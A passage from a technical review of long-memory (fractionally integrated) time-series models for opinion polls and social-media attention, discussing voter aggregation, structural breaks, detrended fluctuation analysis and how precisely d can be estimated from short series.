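This explanation also requires that the size of a voter's reaction be unrelated to how long it lasts. Dolado and colleagues assume this explicitly, but we might expect committed voters to react less. Suppose each voter gives weight α to their previous opinion and weight 1 − α to today's news. With the Beta(0.7, 0.3) electorate, only 5% of the initial effect on the average then remains after a week, instead of 42%. The effects over all later days have a finite sum, so the long memory disappears even though the mix of voters is the same.

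Box-Steffensmeier and Smith's approach doesn't specify which voters have persistent opinions. For approval of the US Congress, Box-Steffensmeier and Tomlinson list three possibilities: the most politically sophisticated people may have the most stable opinions, they may have the least stable, or both the most and least sophisticated may have more stable opinions than people in the middle. They expect a fractional series in all three cases because voters would differ enough in each. The argument therefore applies widely, but we learn little from a fractional d about which voters' opinions persist.

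Another problem is that the theory averages each voter's log-odds, whereas analysts take the log-odds of the average poll share, which is a different number. Dolado and colleagues tested how much this matters by simulating 1,000 voters over 600 periods, 500 times. The average of the log-odds had an estimated d of 0.70, as intended, but the log-odds of the average had a d of only 0.44. They concluded correctly that long memory survives the change of scale, but the fall of 0.26 means that an analyst can't read the mix of voters directly from a poll's d. In *Modelling political popularity*, a correction published in 2002, Byers, Davidson and Peel supply a missing step in their aggregation argument and maintain that monthly polls should follow a fractional process.

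Polls could also inherit long memory from the economy. If the common shocks have memory d_w, the formula becomes d = 1 − v + d_w. Dolado and colleagues set d_w to zero because news is unpredictable. But voters may respond to the level of unemployment as well as to surprises in it, and Jones, Nielsen and Popiel (2014), in *A fractionally cointegrated VAR analysis of economic voting and political support*, cite estimates of d around 0.8 for Canadian unemployment. Using monthly Gallup polls from September 1974 to December 2000, they found a long-run relationship linking support for Canada's Liberals and Progressive Conservatives to unemployment and interest rates. In Spain, by contrast, Dolado and colleagues found that neither inflation nor unemployment had a significant effect. The two sources of memory can't both contribute fully, since v = 0.3 and d_w = 0.8 would give d = 1.5, far above any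 estimate from polls.

### Estimates from monthly and quarterly polls

Byers and colleagues provide the best evidence on Britain. In their 1997 study, they used monthly Gallup polls from September 1960 to May 1995 and estimated d at 0.78 for the Conservatives and 0.73 for Labour. The 2005 paper extended the Gallup series in both directions and added polls from MORI and ICM. Dolado and colleagues used a quarterly Spanish survey of about 2,500 people. The table also includes the estimate for the US Congress from the previous section.

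| Series | Period | Frequency | Estimated d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives, Gallup | 1948–2000 | Monthly | 0.71 |
| Labour, Gallup | 1948–2000 | Monthly | 0.71 |
| Conservatives, MORI | 1979–2005 | Monthly | 0.77 |
| Labour, MORI | 1979–2005 | Monthly | 0.74 |
| Conservatives, ICM | 1987–2005 | Monthly | 0.65 |
| Labour, ICM | 1987–2005 | Monthly | 0.68 |
| People's Party (AP-PP), Spain | 1978–1999 | Quarterly | 0.83 |
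| Socialists (PSOE), Spain | 1978–1999 | Quarterly | 0.69 |
| Communists and United Left (PCE-IU), Spain | 1978–1999 | Quarterly | 0.74 |
| Catalan nationalists (CiU) | 1978–1999 | Quarterly | 0.59 |
| Basque nationalists (PNV) | 1978–1999 | Quarterly | 0.33 |
| Approval of the US Congress | 1974–1993 | Quarterly | 0.72 |

Jones and colleagues place the 1996 estimates of d for American party identification by Box-Steffensmeier and Smith in the same range, about 0.6 to 0.8. Byers, Davidson and Peel extended their analysis to eight countries in *The dynamics of aggregate political popularity* (2000). Dolado and colleagues report that the estimates there were around 0.7, and add that this figure is an empirical regularity with no theory behind it. Aggregation can explain a d of 0.7, but it could equally explain 0.4 or 0.9.

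A criterion that penalises extra parameters selected the FARIMA(0,d,0) model for every British and Spanish series in the table. For approval of Congress, however, Box-Steffensmeier and Tomlinson needed three AR and three MA terms.

The British estimates also depend on the period. For the Conservatives in MORI's polls, d was 0.85 (standard error 0.06) up to September 1995 and 0.50 (0.07) afterwards, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Labour's d fell from 0.80 to 0.62. Two of the three pollsters switched to telephone interviews in the mid-1990s, but MORI didn't, and Byers and colleagues concluded that the switch didn't cause the fall. They suggested that estimates from small samples may be biased, or that the mix of voters was changing. Mellon (2016) offers some support for a changing mix. In surveys that re-interviewed the same people, fewer than a quarter of British voters switched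 party between elections until the 1990s, and switching has become more common since. If this means fewer voters with an α close to 1, d should fall. A forecaster who uses a d of 0.7 from an old British study may therefore overestimate how long a shock lasts.

### Are regional parties different?

Dolado and colleagues explain the low Spanish values of d by the kind of voter each party attracts. They count a voter as committed if α is 0.8 or more, and calculate that 50% of the People's Party's responsive supporters are committed, compared with 35% for the Socialists, 20% for the Catalan nationalists and 5% for the Basque nationalists. But the Basque party's share barely moves, which suggests its voters aren't fickle, so the paper adds a category of "militants", whose support is practically constant. On this reading, the regional parties have many militants, and the low d describes only the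 minority of supporters who react to news. The paper derives all these percentages from d, however, so they aren't independent evidence for the explanation.

Sampling error is a simpler explanation. The Basque party's support averaged 1.05%, or about 26 people in a sample of 2,500. In a simple random sample of that size, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 0.20 points, and the actual figure over the whole period was 0.22. Nearly all the recorded movement could therefore be noise, which has no memory and lowers the estimate of d. For the Catalan party, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 0.31 points, compared with an actual 0.58. For the Socialists, it would produce only 0.9, compared with nearly 11.

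This problem matters more for daily polls, because opinion changes less in a day than in a quarter, but each new sample still has its own error. Vera Valdés (2021), in *Nonfractional Long Range Dependence*, cites a finding that fractionally differenced processes are "brittle", meaning that even a little independent noise changes how their variance behaves. A low estimate of d from noisy polls may therefore reflect the sample size more than the persistence of voters' opinions.

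### A close relative of FARIMA

Even if aggregation is the true source of long memory, FARIMA may only approximate the resulting series. Haldrup and Vera-Valdés showed that applying (1 − B)^d, with the correct d, to an average of voters with individual shocks removes the long memory. However, the remaining autocorrelations decline in proportion to k^(−1−2d), where k is the lag, and ARMA terms can't match this power-law decline exactly. The mismatch is smallest when d is close to 1/2 and grows as d falls.

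Their proof covers only d below 1/2, which excludes most of the polls in the table. With common shocks, the approximation can be much better, and for one family of Beta distributions it is exact. Granger expected FARIMA to approximate aggregated series well, but Vera Valdés recounts that he later placed fractional differencing among the "empty boxes" of theory because he doubted that the actual economy produces such processes. Over a horizon of a few days, the mismatch probably matters less than the error in estimating d.

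Haldrup and Vera-Valdés also found that estimates of d approach the theoretical value very slowly. They averaged 10,000 simulated AR(1) series, each 10,000 periods long. Where the theoretical d was 0.45, the mean estimate was 0.49, and where it was 0.20, the mean estimate was 0.29. With shorter series, the estimates were consistently too high. This matters for polling because no pollster has 10,000 days of polls, even though an electorate easily has 10,000 voters.

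Long memory can also arise without the AR(1) equation. In Davidson and Sibbertsen's model, each person keeps roughly the same position for a spell and then switches to another. Most spells are short, but the probability that one lasts more than c days falls only as fast as c^(−a), with a between 1 and 2. The average over many independent people then has long memory with d = 1 − a/2, and a linear model such as FARIMA can describe it. This may be a more natural model of voters who stay with one party for years and then leave. The result requires people to switch at different times; if many switch on the same day, the average jumps.

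### Structural breaks as a rival explanation

Such a jump can be a structural break, a lasting shift in the level around which a series moves. A new leader might move a party from around 30% to around 36%, where it stays until something else happens. If the polls merely vary at random around each level, they have no long memory in the usual sense. But days in the same period tend to have similar values, even weeks apart, so the sample autocorrelations decline slowly.

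Francis Diebold and Atsushi Inoue showed that a series with occasional shifts in level can closely resemble a fractional one. Their construction, as described by Davidson and Sibbertsen, adds independent noise to a level that changes with a small probability each period. If that probability is proportional to T^(2d−2), where T is the length of the series, the variance of the running total grows at the same rate as for a fractional series, T^(1+2d). With d = 0.7 and a constant of proportionality of 1, a series of 100 days would have about six shifts and a series of 1,000 days about 16.

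Davidson and Sibbertsen object that the construction makes the frequency of breaks depend on the amount of data collected, which no real process would do. If shifts kept arriving at six per 100 days, a long enough record would look like a random walk. The objection is sound in theory, but it doesn't help an analyst whose data are limited to one 100-day campaign.

They also point out that the two kinds of series differ in ways that autocorrelations don't show. A linear model fitted across sudden jumps tends to leave clusters of large errors around them, so a test for clustering in the squared errors can detect the difference. Their simulations used 20,000 observations. In 100 days with two or three jumps, the test would have few clusters to detect.

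Byers and colleagues reported many outliers in the long British series. For both parties in the Gallup data from 1948 to 2000, large errors followed one another more often than chance would explain, but the MORI and ICM series showed no significant clustering. Changes in polling practice could also produce this clustering, so it is only a hint of breaks.

The political history of two parties is another reason to be suspicious of their high estimates of d, because a few large shifts in support may have raised them. The Spanish centre party UCD won the first two general elections of the new democracy, collapsed in 1982 and soon disappeared. The predecessor of the People's Party was a natural destination for many of UCD's voters. Support for the People's Party ranged from 3.1% to 26.4% in the survey, and it has the highest d in the table, but Dolado and colleagues did not include a break in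 their model. In Britain, the MORI series that gives the Conservatives a d of 0.85 includes September 1992, when the government's forced exit from the European Exchange Rate Mechanism badly damaged the party.

The ceiling on support is also a problem for models with d above 1/2, because the series they produce will eventually wander outside any limits. Sakaguchi and Honjo (2015), in *Anomalous Fluctuations in Autoregressive Models with Long-Term Memory*, measured the typical change in British government approval over intervals of m months between 1979 and 2013. It grew in proportion to m^0.375 up to about 25 months, which corresponds to d = 0.875, and then levelled off. They reproduced this pattern with an autoregression whose weights decline as a power of the lag, but which has a finite variance and, by the usual definition, no long memory. So a FARIMA model with a high d can describe changes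 over weeks or months but be wrong about decades, which matters little for forecasting next week's poll.

### What each view implies for a forecast

Political scientists have argued over how to tell structural breaks from long memory. Lebo and Young (2009), in *The Comparative Dynamics of Party Support in Great Britain*, studied how satisfaction with party leaders affects support for the three main British parties. Mark Pickup responded that structural breaks in such series can look like long memory. Young and Lebo replied that the apparent breaks were better seen as large shocks that fade slowly. Keele, Linn and Webb (2016) and Grant and Lebo later had a wider dispute about fractional methods. John Freeman, who commented on that exchange, thought it had produced little significant progress.

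The disagreement affects forecasts after a large move, such as the candidate's fall from 40% to 34%. A forecaster who believes in a break sets the new level at 34% and expects no recovery, while one who uses a FARIMA(0,0.7,0) model expects the share to return towards 40%. The table compares their forecasts on the day of the drop and after seven daily polls in a row at 34%. For simplicity, it assumes that every poll before the scandal was exactly 40% and applies the model directly to the percentages.

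| When the forecaster makes the forecast | Horizon | Break to 34% | FARIMA, d = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day of the drop | 1 day | 34.0% | 35.8% |
| Day of the drop | 7 days | 34.0% | 37.5% |
| After seven polls at 34% | 1 day | 34.0% | 34.5% |
| After seven polls at 34% | 7 days | 34.0% | 35.7% |

If the drop really is a break, the next-day FARIMA forecasts are soon nearly right, because the model gives most of its weight to recent polls. The week-ahead forecasts adjust more slowly and are still 1.7 points too high after seven polls.

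A forecaster who declares a break takes a different risk, because on the day of the drop nobody knows whether 34% is a new level, a shock that will fade or partly an unlucky sample. That forecaster must also discard the earlier polls and estimate the new level from the few taken since the drop. If each poll has a sampling error of 1.5 points, the average of three has an error of about 0.9. The FARIMA forecaster keeps the whole series and doesn't need to date the break, but assumes that the old average of 40% still helps predict future polls.

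## Do social-media and news series have long memory?

Wells, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *The Temporal Turn in Communication Research*, extend the aggregation argument from opinion polls to online attention, since some people may stop posting about a scandal within hours while others return to it for months. They expect fractionally integrated series to become more common as researchers collect finer-grained data.

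Published results range from almost no memory to a random walk, partly because researchers measure different quantities over periods from seconds to years.

### Volume, share, sentiment and followers

Posting volume is the number of posts, mentions or articles in each period. It can't fall below zero but can increase tenfold in a day, so researchers often take logarithms, which turn a doubling into the same increase at any level. Volume also depends on when people are awake. *The Times They Are Rarely A-Changin’* (Tucker, Nagler and Bonneau, 2021) uses the Twitter histories of about 25,000 people in six time zones to show how strongly activity follows a daily rhythm. Analysts therefore have to remove the daily cycle from hourly counts before looking for long memory.

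A candidate's share of mentions is the number of mentions of that candidate divided by the total for all candidates. Dividing by the total largely removes the daily rhythm and the general growth of interest before an election. However, a scandal that increases mentions of one candidate lowers the other candidates' shares, even if the number of posts about them hasn't changed.

Sentiment is the average tone of posts or articles, which researchers usually score with software. If only a few texts appear each day, the daily average is noisy, and this noise can hide long memory, as sampling error does in polls.

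A follower count is a running total of people gained minus people lost. If the daily net gains are independent, the count has d = 1, and if the net gains have d = 0.3, the count has d = 1.3. A forecaster would normally model the net gains and add them up. Wells and colleagues mention growth in Twitter followers as an example of an integrated series but give no estimate of its d.

### How detrended fluctuation analysis works

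Much of the research on online activity comes from physicists, who often estimate the Hurst exponent H with detrended fluctuation analysis (DFA). This method measures how far the running total of a series strays over short and long periods. Garas, Garcia and colleagues (2012), in *Emotional persistence in online chatting communities*, describe the steps:

1. Subtract the mean from every value and calculate the running total.
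2. Cut the running total into windows of s observations each.
3. Fit a straight line within each window and subtract it.
4. Calculate the root mean square of what remains across all windows, called F(s).
5. Repeat with other window lengths and plot log F(s) against log s. The slope is the estimate of H.

If the values are independent, their running total is a random walk, whose typical distance from its starting point grows with the square root of time. Quadrupling the window length then doubles F(s), so the slope is log 2/log 4 = 0.5. If high values tend to follow high values, the total moves further. For example, if F(s) rises from 2 to 7 as the windows lengthen from 8 days to 32, the slope is log 3.5/log 4 = 0.90. For a stationary series, the slope is H = d + 1/2, so d = 0.4.

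Many researchers fit a quadratic curve in step 3 instead of a line, which also removes a steady trend in the original series. A nonstationary series with d = 0.7 has a slope of about 1.2, but some researchers subtract 1 and report H = 0.2, which describes the daily changes. A reader who takes that H to describe the level would conclude that the series quickly reverses itself, when it is as persistent as a typical poll.

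DFA also needs several windows of each length. Rocha (2026), in *Stable Sentiment and Persistent Dynamics in U.S. Economic News over 45 Years*, requires at least four, so 100 days of data allow windows of at most 25 days. Over such short windows, DFA can give a high H for a series that has no long memory. When Rocha fitted an AR(1) to daily news sentiment and simulated the fitted model, the average H was 0.73 for windows of 7 to 81 days and 0.52 for windows of 81 to 1,095 days. The correct long-run value is 0.5.

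### Mentions during a presidential debate

The estimates most directly comparable with those for polls come from the first debate between Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton in 2016. Wells and colleagues counted the tweets that mentioned each candidate in each 10-second interval. The plotted series looked like a unit-root process, but its autocorrelations started high and declined at a moderate rate, which suggested fractional integration. They estimated d at 0.48 for Trump and 0.44 for Clinton. In a FARIMA(0,d,0) series with d = 0.48, 21% of a shock remains after one minute and 2% after 90 minutes.

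The article gives no standard errors and doesn't name the estimator. Both estimates are also close to 1/2, the upper limit in software for stationary series, so the true persistence may be greater.

Long memory in tweets sent during a debate may also have a different source from long memory in daily series. Each question or exchange in a debate lasts several minutes and can raise or lower the attention a candidate gets. Like structural breaks in polls, these shifts make the autocorrelations decline slowly. Wells and colleagues also describe earlier work on a 2012 debate, in which the number of tweets in each 30-second period depended strongly on the candidates' facial expressions and gestures. Such reactions to a live broadcast probably have little to do with why people still post about a candidate days later.

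### Bursts of messages

People often send many messages in a short time and then none for days or weeks. Rybski, Buldyrev and colleagues (2012), in *Communication activity in a social network*, examined whether these bursts could explain long memory in online messaging. They used data from a social and dating site where almost 30,000 members sent more than 500,000 messages over 492 days. The weekly counts had an H of about 0.5 among members who sent only one or two messages. H rose with activity, reaching 0.91 among very active members.

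Suppose the probability of a gap of length t between one person's messages declines in proportion to t^(−μ). Even if each gap is independent of the last, the occasional very long gaps create long quiet periods. The resulting H depends on μ:

- H = μ/2 when μ is between 1 and 2
- H = 2 − μ/2 when μ is between 2 and 3
- H = 0.5 when μ is above 3

For all members together, μ was about 1.5, which gives H = 0.75. The formula for μ between 2 and 3 is equivalent to Davidson and Sibbertsen's result for people who switch positions after spells of very uneven length, with their a equal to μ − 1.

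Rybski and colleagues then put the gaps between each member's messages in random order, keeping the length of each gap. H stayed almost as high, so the gap lengths alone could explain the long memory in individual messaging. The exact values of H are uncertain because the analysis used windows of up to 70 weeks, about the length of the whole record.

For the whole community, the order of busy and quiet periods did matter. Rybski and colleagues subtracted the average for each hour of the day from the hourly total of messages and found an H of about 0.9, which fell to 0.5 when they shuffled the gaps between messages. Posts about a well-known candidate resemble this total more than they resemble one person's messages, because so many people contribute that long gaps are rare.

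Rybski and colleagues do not settle on a cause. One explanation they suggest is that messages come in cascades, as when a group of friends writes back and forth until they agree on a time to meet. The site's growth and decline may also have raised H, since the data cover its entire life. DFA removes simple trends within each window, but not every change in the number of active members.

Garas and colleagues found much weaker persistence in emotional tone. They scored about 2.5 million posts in 20 chat channels as negative, neutral or positive. The channels' mean H was 0.572, which corresponds to a d of only 0.07, and shuffling the posts removed even this slight persistence. The autocorrelation function showed no evidence of memory. They measured time in posts instead of hours, and a typical channel had roughly 3,000 posts a day, so the result is weak evidence about how tone changes from day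 to day.

### Forty-five years of news sentiment

Rocha studied the longest daily record, an index of the tone of economic news in 24 US newspapers that covers 16,737 days from January 1980 to October 2025. A Dickey–Fuller test rejected d = 1, and a KPSS test rejected stationarity around a fixed level. Both results would be expected if d were between 0 and 1.

Before applying DFA, Rocha removed weekly, annual and other regular cycles and replaced the most extreme 2.5% of days with the median of the surrounding days. H was then 0.67 for windows of 7 to 81 days and 0.94 for windows of 81 to 1,095 days. The 0.67 is no evidence of long memory, since the simulated AR(1) series had an even higher H over the same windows, but the 0.94 is much stronger evidence because the AR(1) series had an H of only 0.52 over the longer windows.

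This evidence depends largely on how Rocha cleaned the data. In the raw index, the slope for windows longer than about 110 days was close to zero, which would mean that the slow movements strongly reverse themselves. Rocha considers this unrealistic and plausibly suspects that publication cycles and extreme days distorted the estimate.

The higher figure, even if correct, would be a poor guide to tomorrow's sentiment. An H of 0.94 corresponds to d = 0.44, and a FARIMA(0,0.44,0) series would have an autocorrelation of 0.79 between one day and the next, compared with only about 0.35 in the raw index. The series seems to combine slow changes in tone with a lot of daily noise, so a FARIMA model would need AR or MA terms to fit it. Without them, a forecaster who set d at 0.44 would give too much weight to today's value.

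Rocha also estimated H in overlapping three-year spans to see whether persistence had changed. For windows from a week to a few months, H fell by about 0.07 between 1980 and 1995, barely changed until 2008, and rose by about 0.09 between 2009 and 2025. He or she then simulated sentiment as the sum of a long-memory component and a short-memory one, adjusting both to reproduce the observed values of H. In the best match, the long-memory component had a d of 0.28 in the first period, 0.36 in the second and 0.45 in the third.

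These values of d describe one hidden component of a model and are not FARIMA estimates for the index. Rocha warns that other values or mechanisms might fit as well. The values also rise throughout, whereas the observed H fell before it rose. The clearest evidence of a change is therefore the modest rise in H since 2009. This evidence applies only to newspapers, because the index contains no social-media posts.

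Long spells of negative sentiment also lasted longer than positive ones. A FARIMA model can't reproduce this difference, because it applies the same weights to good and bad news.

### Daily tweets, likes and articles

Daily social-media data offer less support for long memory. Eom, Puliga and colleagues (2015), in *Twitter-Based Analysis of the Dynamics of Collective Attention to Political Parties*, counted tweets about 17 party campaigns before two elections in Italy and one in Bulgaria. The daily changes in the logarithm of tweet volume were roughly normally distributed and showed no pattern over time, so they concluded that log volume follows a random walk with a trend, which would mean d = 1.

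A series that fluctuates around a steady trend can also have both properties, so they don't establish a unit root. Other results in the paper suggest that many of the series were less persistent. For some parties, the autocorrelation was close to zero at lags of two days or more, which would be unusual for a random walk. Eom and colleagues attribute the high autocorrelation for other parties, such as Italy's Five Star Movement, to strong growth with relatively small fluctuations. Tweets about that party grew by about 3% a day before the 2013 election, and such a trend produces high autocorrelations even without long memory.

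The fitted curves also give reason to doubt the random walk. The expected range of a random walk around its trend is seven times as wide after 49 days as after one day. Eom and colleagues drew a band of constant relative width around each trend and reported a good fit apart from some large spikes. A constant band looks more like temporary fluctuation around a trend than a random walk. However, the series lasted only 13 to 53 days, which is too short to distinguish the two conclusively.

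In *Fractal Time Series Analysis of Social Network Activities*, Kirichenko and Bulakh (2019) analysed daily likes and reposts in three Facebook communities about Bitcoin and its underlying technology. Their series covered 284 days, which is closer to the length of a long campaign.

| Facebook community | H, likes | H, reposts | Implied d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin product/service | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.04 to 0.05 |
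| Bitcoin finance company | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.13 to 0.14 |
| Blockchain group | 0.41 | 0.45 | −0.09 to −0.05 |

The paper gives no standard errors, and estimates this close to 0.5 from 284 days are weak evidence of any memory. Kirichenko and Bulakh also used a version of DFA that can give more weight to small or large fluctuations. For reposts in the Blockchain group, the slope was 1.41 when small fluctuations dominated and 0.23 when large ones did. If this difference is real, small movements persist while large spikes fade quickly, and a FARIMA model with a single d would predict that spikes fade more slowly than they do.

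Two studies of Trump's tweets and news coverage used data from 325 days between June 2015 and May 2016, enough to try a fractional model, but neither tried one. *How Trump Drove Coverage to the Nomination* (Wells, Shah and colleagues, 2016) used regressions and vector autoregressions, which predict several series from one another's recent values. Dickey–Fuller and KPSS tests gave no sign of a unit root in the daily series, although the team's 2019 article describes political news volume as often integrated. *Trump, Twitter, and news media responsiveness* (Wells, Shah and colleagues, 2020) compared coverage of four candidates using Prais–Winsten regression, which treats the errors as an AR(1) process.

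In the 2016 study, the correlation between one day's regression error and the next day's was between 0.41 and 0.55. A correlation of 0.5 fits both an AR(1) with a coefficient of 0.5 and a FARIMA(0,d,0) series with d = 1/3. An analyst would need longer lags to tell which model describes Trump's coverage better, because the correlation at seven days would be about 0.01 in the AR(1) and 0.26 in the FARIMA series.

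### Can the same tweets revert in hours and drift for weeks?

Auconi, Federico and colleagues (2024), in *Fluctuations and extreme events in the public attention on Italian legislative elections*, reanalysed the 2013 Italian tweets that Eom and colleagues had collected. They found that attention reverted to its average within hours, whereas the earlier study had found a random walk.

Auconi and colleagues analysed the logarithm of each party's share of mentions, and fitted a continuous-time version of an AR(1) to changes over 30 minutes to 30 hours. About 37% of a deviation remained after roughly three hours, and less than 1% would remain by the next day. Reversion took about twice as long in a shorter dataset, which covered two weeks of the 2022 election dominated by a television debate and a public quarrel between two candidates.

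The choice of series explains part of the disagreement. Eom and colleagues studied volume, which tends to rise as an election approaches, whereas using each party's share removes any growth common to all parties. The time scale explains more of it. Auconi and colleagues left slower changes in popularity out of their model, and for predictions they re-estimated each party's average from the previous 40 hours. Their result therefore describes how attention moves around its recent average, which may itself drift over days or weeks.

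For a forecaster with daily data, that drift matters most. If shares only reverted over three hours, the correlation between one day's average and the next would be about 0.07, so yesterday's value would hardly help predict today's. Any useful persistence must come from the slower drift, and the study doesn't establish whether that drift has long memory.

Bursts of attention also make persistence harder to judge. Auconi and colleagues found more very large movements than their model predicted, and linked several to unexpected events, such as a row over a comedian's routine about Silvio Berlusconi at the Sanremo music festival. An event like this makes the series look less persistent if attention returns to normal within hours, because it raises only one daily count, but more persistent if new developments keep attention high for a week.

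The speed of conversation can change too. Desiderio, Aiello and colleagues (2024), in *The dynamics of the Reddit collective action*, studied discussion of GameStop before and after its share price soared in January 2021. The average time between a Reddit comment and its direct replies fell from about 2.5 hours to half an hour as the story reached a wider public. A model fitted to a quiet period may therefore poorly estimate how quickly attention fades during a major event.

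### Does a d measured over seconds apply to days?

The table converts the main results to d. The last two rows show what each study's model implies, since neither study estimated d.

| Study | Series | Unit of time | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wells and colleagues (2019) | Mentions during a debate | 10 seconds | 0.44 to 0.48 |
| Rybski and colleagues | Messages in a whole community | Hour | About 0.4 |
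| Garas and colleagues | Emotion in chat channels | Post | 0.07 |
| Kirichenko and Bulakh | Facebook likes and reposts | Day | −0.09 to 0.14 |
| Rocha | News sentiment, 7–81 days | Day | 0.17 |
| Rocha | News sentiment, 81–1,095 days | Day | 0.44 |
| Auconi and colleagues | Log share of mentions | Minutes to hours | 0, around a drifting average |
| Eom and colleagues | Log volume of tweets | Day | 1 |

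In theory, d shouldn't depend on the unit of time. If F(s) grows in proportion to s^H at every window length, combining 10-second counts into daily counts only changes the units on the horizontal axis of the DFA plot, so the slope remains the same. A d of 0.48 would then apply to both the 10-second and the daily counts.

However, this works only if the same power law holds over the whole range. A 90-minute debate contains 540 ten-second intervals and a day 8,640, so the debate data can't show whether the slope stays the same over a day, let alone a fortnight. In the news index the slope changed at around 81 days, and in the Italian tweets a process lasting a few hours coexisted with slower changes.

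The values for Trump and Clinton are therefore poor starting points for a daily model. Rocha's long-run value describes changes over months and years, which is too long a timescale. To predict the next two weeks of mentions, a forecaster needs to estimate d from the daily series itself, which may contain only 100 observations.

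## How well can d be estimated from a short series?

Software can nearly always produce an estimate of d from 100 daily observations, but the estimate is often too rough to tell a typical poll series from a random walk, and it can suggest long memory in a series that has none. How rough it is depends on the method and, above all, on whether the analyst must also estimate AR or MA terms.

### Estimating d from the slow cycles

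An analyst can write any series of T days as a sum of regular cycles. The slowest takes T days, the next T/2, then T/3 and so on. Cycle number j has the frequency λ_j = 2πj/T, and the periodogram measures its strength, or power:

I(λ_j) = [(Σ yₜ cos λ_j t)² + (Σ yₜ sin λ_j t)²]/(2πT)

In a series with no memory, every cycle has the same power on average. In a fractional series, slow cycles are stronger, and the power at a low frequency λ is roughly proportional to λ^(−2d). A 100-day cycle has about 1.7 times the power of a 50-day cycle when d = 0.4, and about 2.6 times when d = 0.7.

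In 1983, John Geweke and Susan Porter-Hudak proposed estimating d with a regression, now usually called GPH. It regresses the logarithm of the periodogram at the m lowest frequencies λ_j on the logarithm of 4 sin²(λ_j/2), which is close to λ_j² at low frequencies. The estimate of d is the slope with its sign reversed (Ismail and Al-Gounmeein, *Overview of Long Memory for Economic and Financial Time Series Dataset*), and its standard error is about 0.64/√m.

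The local Whittle estimator starts from the same m numbers but uses them more efficiently. It picks the d that minimises

R(d) = ln[(1/m) Σ λ_j^(2d) I(λ_j)] − (2d/m) Σ ln λ_j

Multiplying the periodogram by λ^(2d) flattens it if the trial value of d is right. The multiplication also shrinks the values overall, which the second term corrects for. The standard error is 1/(2√m), about 22% smaller than for GPH.

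This standard error is no longer valid for ordinary local Whittle once d reaches about 3/4, and many polls have d in that range. Katsumi Shimotsu and Peter Phillips solved the problem in 2005 with the exact local Whittle estimator. For each trial d, it applies (1 − B)^d to the series and then calculates the periodogram of the result, so the analyst doesn't need to difference the polls beforehand.

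These three methods estimate only d. A forecaster who uses one still has to difference the series fractionally and then fit any AR and MA terms to the result.

The analyst also has to choose m, the number of cycles to use. A common choice is T^0.6, which for 100 days gives 15 cycles, the shortest lasting about a week. Adding more cycles lowers the standard error, but the shorter cycles also reflect AR terms, MA terms and noise, and the estimators attribute their effects to d.

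### Fitting the whole model at once

The alternative is to choose p and q and estimate d together with φ and θ. Fallaw Sowell worked out the exact maximum likelihood version in 1992. Any trial set of parameters implies a covariance between every pair of days, which the program collects in a T × T matrix V. If the shocks follow a normal distribution, the log-likelihood of the data is

ln L = −½[T ln 2π + ln|V| + (y − μ)′V⁻¹(y − μ)]

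and the program adjusts the parameters until this is as high as possible. Because V describes a stationary series, polls with d near 0.7 need differencing first. According to Keele, Linn and Webb (2016), in *Treating Time with All Due Seriousness*, exact maximum likelihood is the default in Stata and in a popular R package.

Conditional sum of squares is simpler. For each trial set of parameters, it calculates the shocks that would have produced the data, treating everything before day 1 as zero. It then chooses the parameters that give the smallest sum of squared shocks. Nielsen and Shibaev fitted their single-party FARIMA models to British polls this way.

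The five polls from the earlier example (41, 40, 42, 39 and 34%, around an average of 40%) illustrate the calculation. The squared shocks add up to 42.0 with d = 0, 42.8 with d = 0.4, 41.7 with d = 0.7 and 40.0 with d = 1. The least-squares estimate among these four values would be d = 1, but the sums are so close that we can learn nothing about d from five days.

In long series, maximum likelihood and conditional sum of squares estimate d with the same standard error. Ben Hariz and colleagues give the general formula for the standard error of least squares when d is between 0 and 1/2. The standard error depends on how much the calculated shocks change when d changes slightly. In a FARIMA(0,d,0) model, a small change in d alters today's calculated shock in proportion to a sum of past shocks with weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The squares of those weights add up to π²/6, so for a series of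 T observations the variance of the estimate is 6/(π²T) and its standard error is 0.78/√T.

That simple result assumes that shocks are independent. Ben Hariz and colleagues stress that when shocks are uncorrelated but not independent, the true standard error can be very different. Shocks to online attention are probably dependent in this way, because large ones tend to cluster during a scandal.

### How far apart two values of d must be

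The table shows the results of both formulas for four sample lengths. The last, 1,227, is the number of daily polls in Nielsen and Shibaev's main series. The "detectable gap" is 2.8 standard errors. If the true d differs by that much from a hypothesized value, such as 1, a test at the 5% level will reject that value about four times in five.

| Days | Cycles used (T^0.6) | Local Whittle, standard error | Local Whittle, detectable gap | Maximum likelihood, standard error | Maximum likelihood, detectable gap |
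|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 11 | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 15 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| 250 | 27 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| 1,227 | 71 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

For polls, the most important comparison is between d = 0.7 and a random walk (d = 1). Local Whittle can't reliably tell them apart with 100 days of data but can with 250. If 100 days give an estimate of 0.7, the 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 0.95, so the series might be stationary or nearly a random walk. For social-media series, the question is more often whether d is above 0. With 100 days, local Whittle would usually detect a d of 0.4 but usually miss one of 0.2.

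Maximum likelihood looks much better, since 60 days are apparently enough to separate 0.7 from 1. But the 0.78/√T formula assumes that the analyst knows there are no AR or MA terms. Merely estimating one AR coefficient whose true value is zero raises the standard error by 60%, to about 1.25/√T. If the true coefficient is 0.6, the same theory gives 2.56/√T, more than three times the original figure:

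| Days | Standard error of d, no AR term | Standard error of d, AR coefficient of 0.6 estimated too | Detectable gap with the AR term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.72 |
| 250 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| 1,227 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.20 |

With 100 days and one real AR term, an analyst can't reliably tell d = 0.4 from d = 1. Even 250 days aren't enough to tell 0.7 from 1. A second term makes the distinction harder. Keele and colleagues point out that the Stata manual, in an example with 372 observations, cautions against a model with d, one AR term and one MA term because it is so complex.

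All these formulas are also approximations for long series, so in short ones they are more likely to overstate the estimators' accuracy than to understate it.

### Why an AR term can look like long memory

The estimate of d becomes less precise because an AR term and a fractional d both strengthen the slow cycles. Their effects differ noticeably only in cycles that are long relative to a short series. The next table shows the factor by which power rises each time the cycle length doubles, for the two series from earlier sections that each have a correlation of 0.67 between one day and the next.

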